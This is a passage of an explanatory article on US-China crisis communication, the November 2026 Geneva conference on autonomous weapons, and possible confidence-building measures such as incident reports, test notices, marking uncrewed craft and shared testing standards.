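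Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on regular military contacts was meant to make the relationship depend less on the two presidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). That would be an improvement, because China has tended to stop talking when relations are bad. It cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Sceptics therefore doubt that anyone in Beijing would answer a new crisis line.

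### The autonomous weapons conference in Geneva

While Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were discussing whether to write binding rules on the same subject. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that produced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, decide by consensus. They had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years when their review conference opened on 16 November 2026.

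The majority wanted to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist, a legal news site. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. They argued that the laws of war were not written with machines choosing targets in mind. For example, a commander must weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military gain, and it is not obvious how to do this before software has picked the targets.

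Russia replied that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. It has also argued that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and proceed by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. American diplomats have long held that better software can make attacks more accurate, so a broad ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Trump, in Shenzhen that week, opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

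Both governments have a point about existing law, since deliberately attacking a school is illegal whoever or whatever chooses the target. But that does not explain why they opposed writing down what the law requires of people who use such weapons, especially if Trump had just agreed with Xi that a human must be involved.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and much of the bargaining then took place behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), who clearly sympathises with the majority, gives the fullest account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening somebody had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday the draft provided for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand. The majority kept giving way through the night. At about two on Saturday morning,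 the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. According to corridor talk, the head of its delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Both were gone by half past three. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and gave the task to a group of government experts for two years, 2027 and 2028. The members will decide afterwards whether the result is binding.

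The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. It is at least a small one, because the group's previous mandate, from 2023, was only to formulate elements of an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The critics are probably right, because any member can still block the result in 2028. The sessions were closed, so citizens have to rely on hallway reports to learn what their governments said.

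Rivals might not have learned much from a binding protocol either. None of the convention's five protocols provides for inspections, and the yearly reports from members of its protocol on mines are about as much information as the convention has ever produced.

Løvold thinks that supporters will now have to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. After the convention's members agreed only modest limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban, which they finished the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European states that border Russia announced in 2025 that they were leaving, but the ban still greatly reduced the trade in mines. Mines were easy to recognise, however, whereas states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. In 2022, for example, China proposed banning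 only weapons that met a list of conditions. One condition was that nobody could stop the weapon after launch, a feature that hardly any army would want.

### What states could tell each other next

States could take several smaller steps without a treaty, such as reporting accidents. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Britain published a summary of its inquiry the following year, listing the system's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles among the causes. Other armies with Patriots could learn from the summary, though an enemy could also learn something about how the system recognised targets. Governments could exchange similar summaries of AI failures, leaving out the details that would help an attacker.

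Britain and the United States were allies, however, and rivals have less reason to be candid or to believe each other. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland. Belarus had warned the Polish military that drones were coming, and said that electronic jamming had sent them off course. Polish officers found the warning useful, but the Polish government concluded that Russia had sent the drones on purpose. An incident report can therefore help a neighbour track a weapon even if the neighbour doubts the explanation that comes with it. The Pentagon's silence about Minab also suggests that governments will not disclose their worst failures.

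States could also give notice before they test autonomous weapons. They already warn ships and aircraft to keep away from weapons tests, so a rival often knows the place and the hours. If they also announced that 20 boats would be manoeuvring without crews, a nearby captain might not mistake a sudden turn for an attack. The rival would not learn about the software, but it would learn where to send a spy ship. Notice would not help with the many tests run inside computers, because outsiders cannot see them and so cannot mistake them for an attack. The notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway announced the launch of a research rocket well in advance, but the news did not reach Russia's radar crews, and President Yeltsin's aides opened the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

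Marking uncrewed craft could help keep an incident from escalating. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it might have killed 150 people and was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire on a crewed American plane nearby. If both men were telling the truth, the difference between a crewed and an uncrewed aircraft helped prevent a larger fight. Standard lights or radio signals would make that difference easier to recognize at sea. But they would also show a rival which boats it could seize or sink without killing anyone, and a navy would turn them off whenever it wanted to hide. A captain would still not know whether a distant operator or a program was steering, which affects how the boat will respond to a warning.

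Two armies may mean quite different things by "reliable". Shared testing standards could address this more basic problem. Suppose the armies agreed that a drone must not attack a fishing boat more than once in 1,000 encounters. A drone that made that mistake once in 1,000 encounters on average would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error, so a clean record over 3,000 varied trials would be fairly good evidence that a drone met the standard. Each army could run the trials privately and announce only whether the drone passed.

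The rival would have to trust the announcement, and the trials would have to resemble real encounters. An army could tune its drone to the agreed scenarios, as AI developers sometimes tune models to well-known tests. A real enemy would try to create situations nobody had tested. A joint standard might still prevent some accidents by giving each army a reason to run tests it might otherwise skip, but it would do little to reassure a government that suspected the other of lying.

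Publishing the procedure for legal reviews would be the easiest step. A state could name the officials in charge, list the questions they ask and explain which software updates require a new review, without mentioning any weapon. Other governments could copy good procedures, and legislators could ask whether officials had followed them. Sceptics answer that publishing a good procedure does not prove that officials follow it. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, how often the Pentagon has used Directive 3000.09. A state could go slightly further and publish yearly totals, such as twelve weapons reviewed, three changed and one rejected. Rivals could not check the totals, and a sudden jump might hint at a secret programme. But the totals would give citizens a reason to question the reviews if the lawyers had rejected nothing in ten years.
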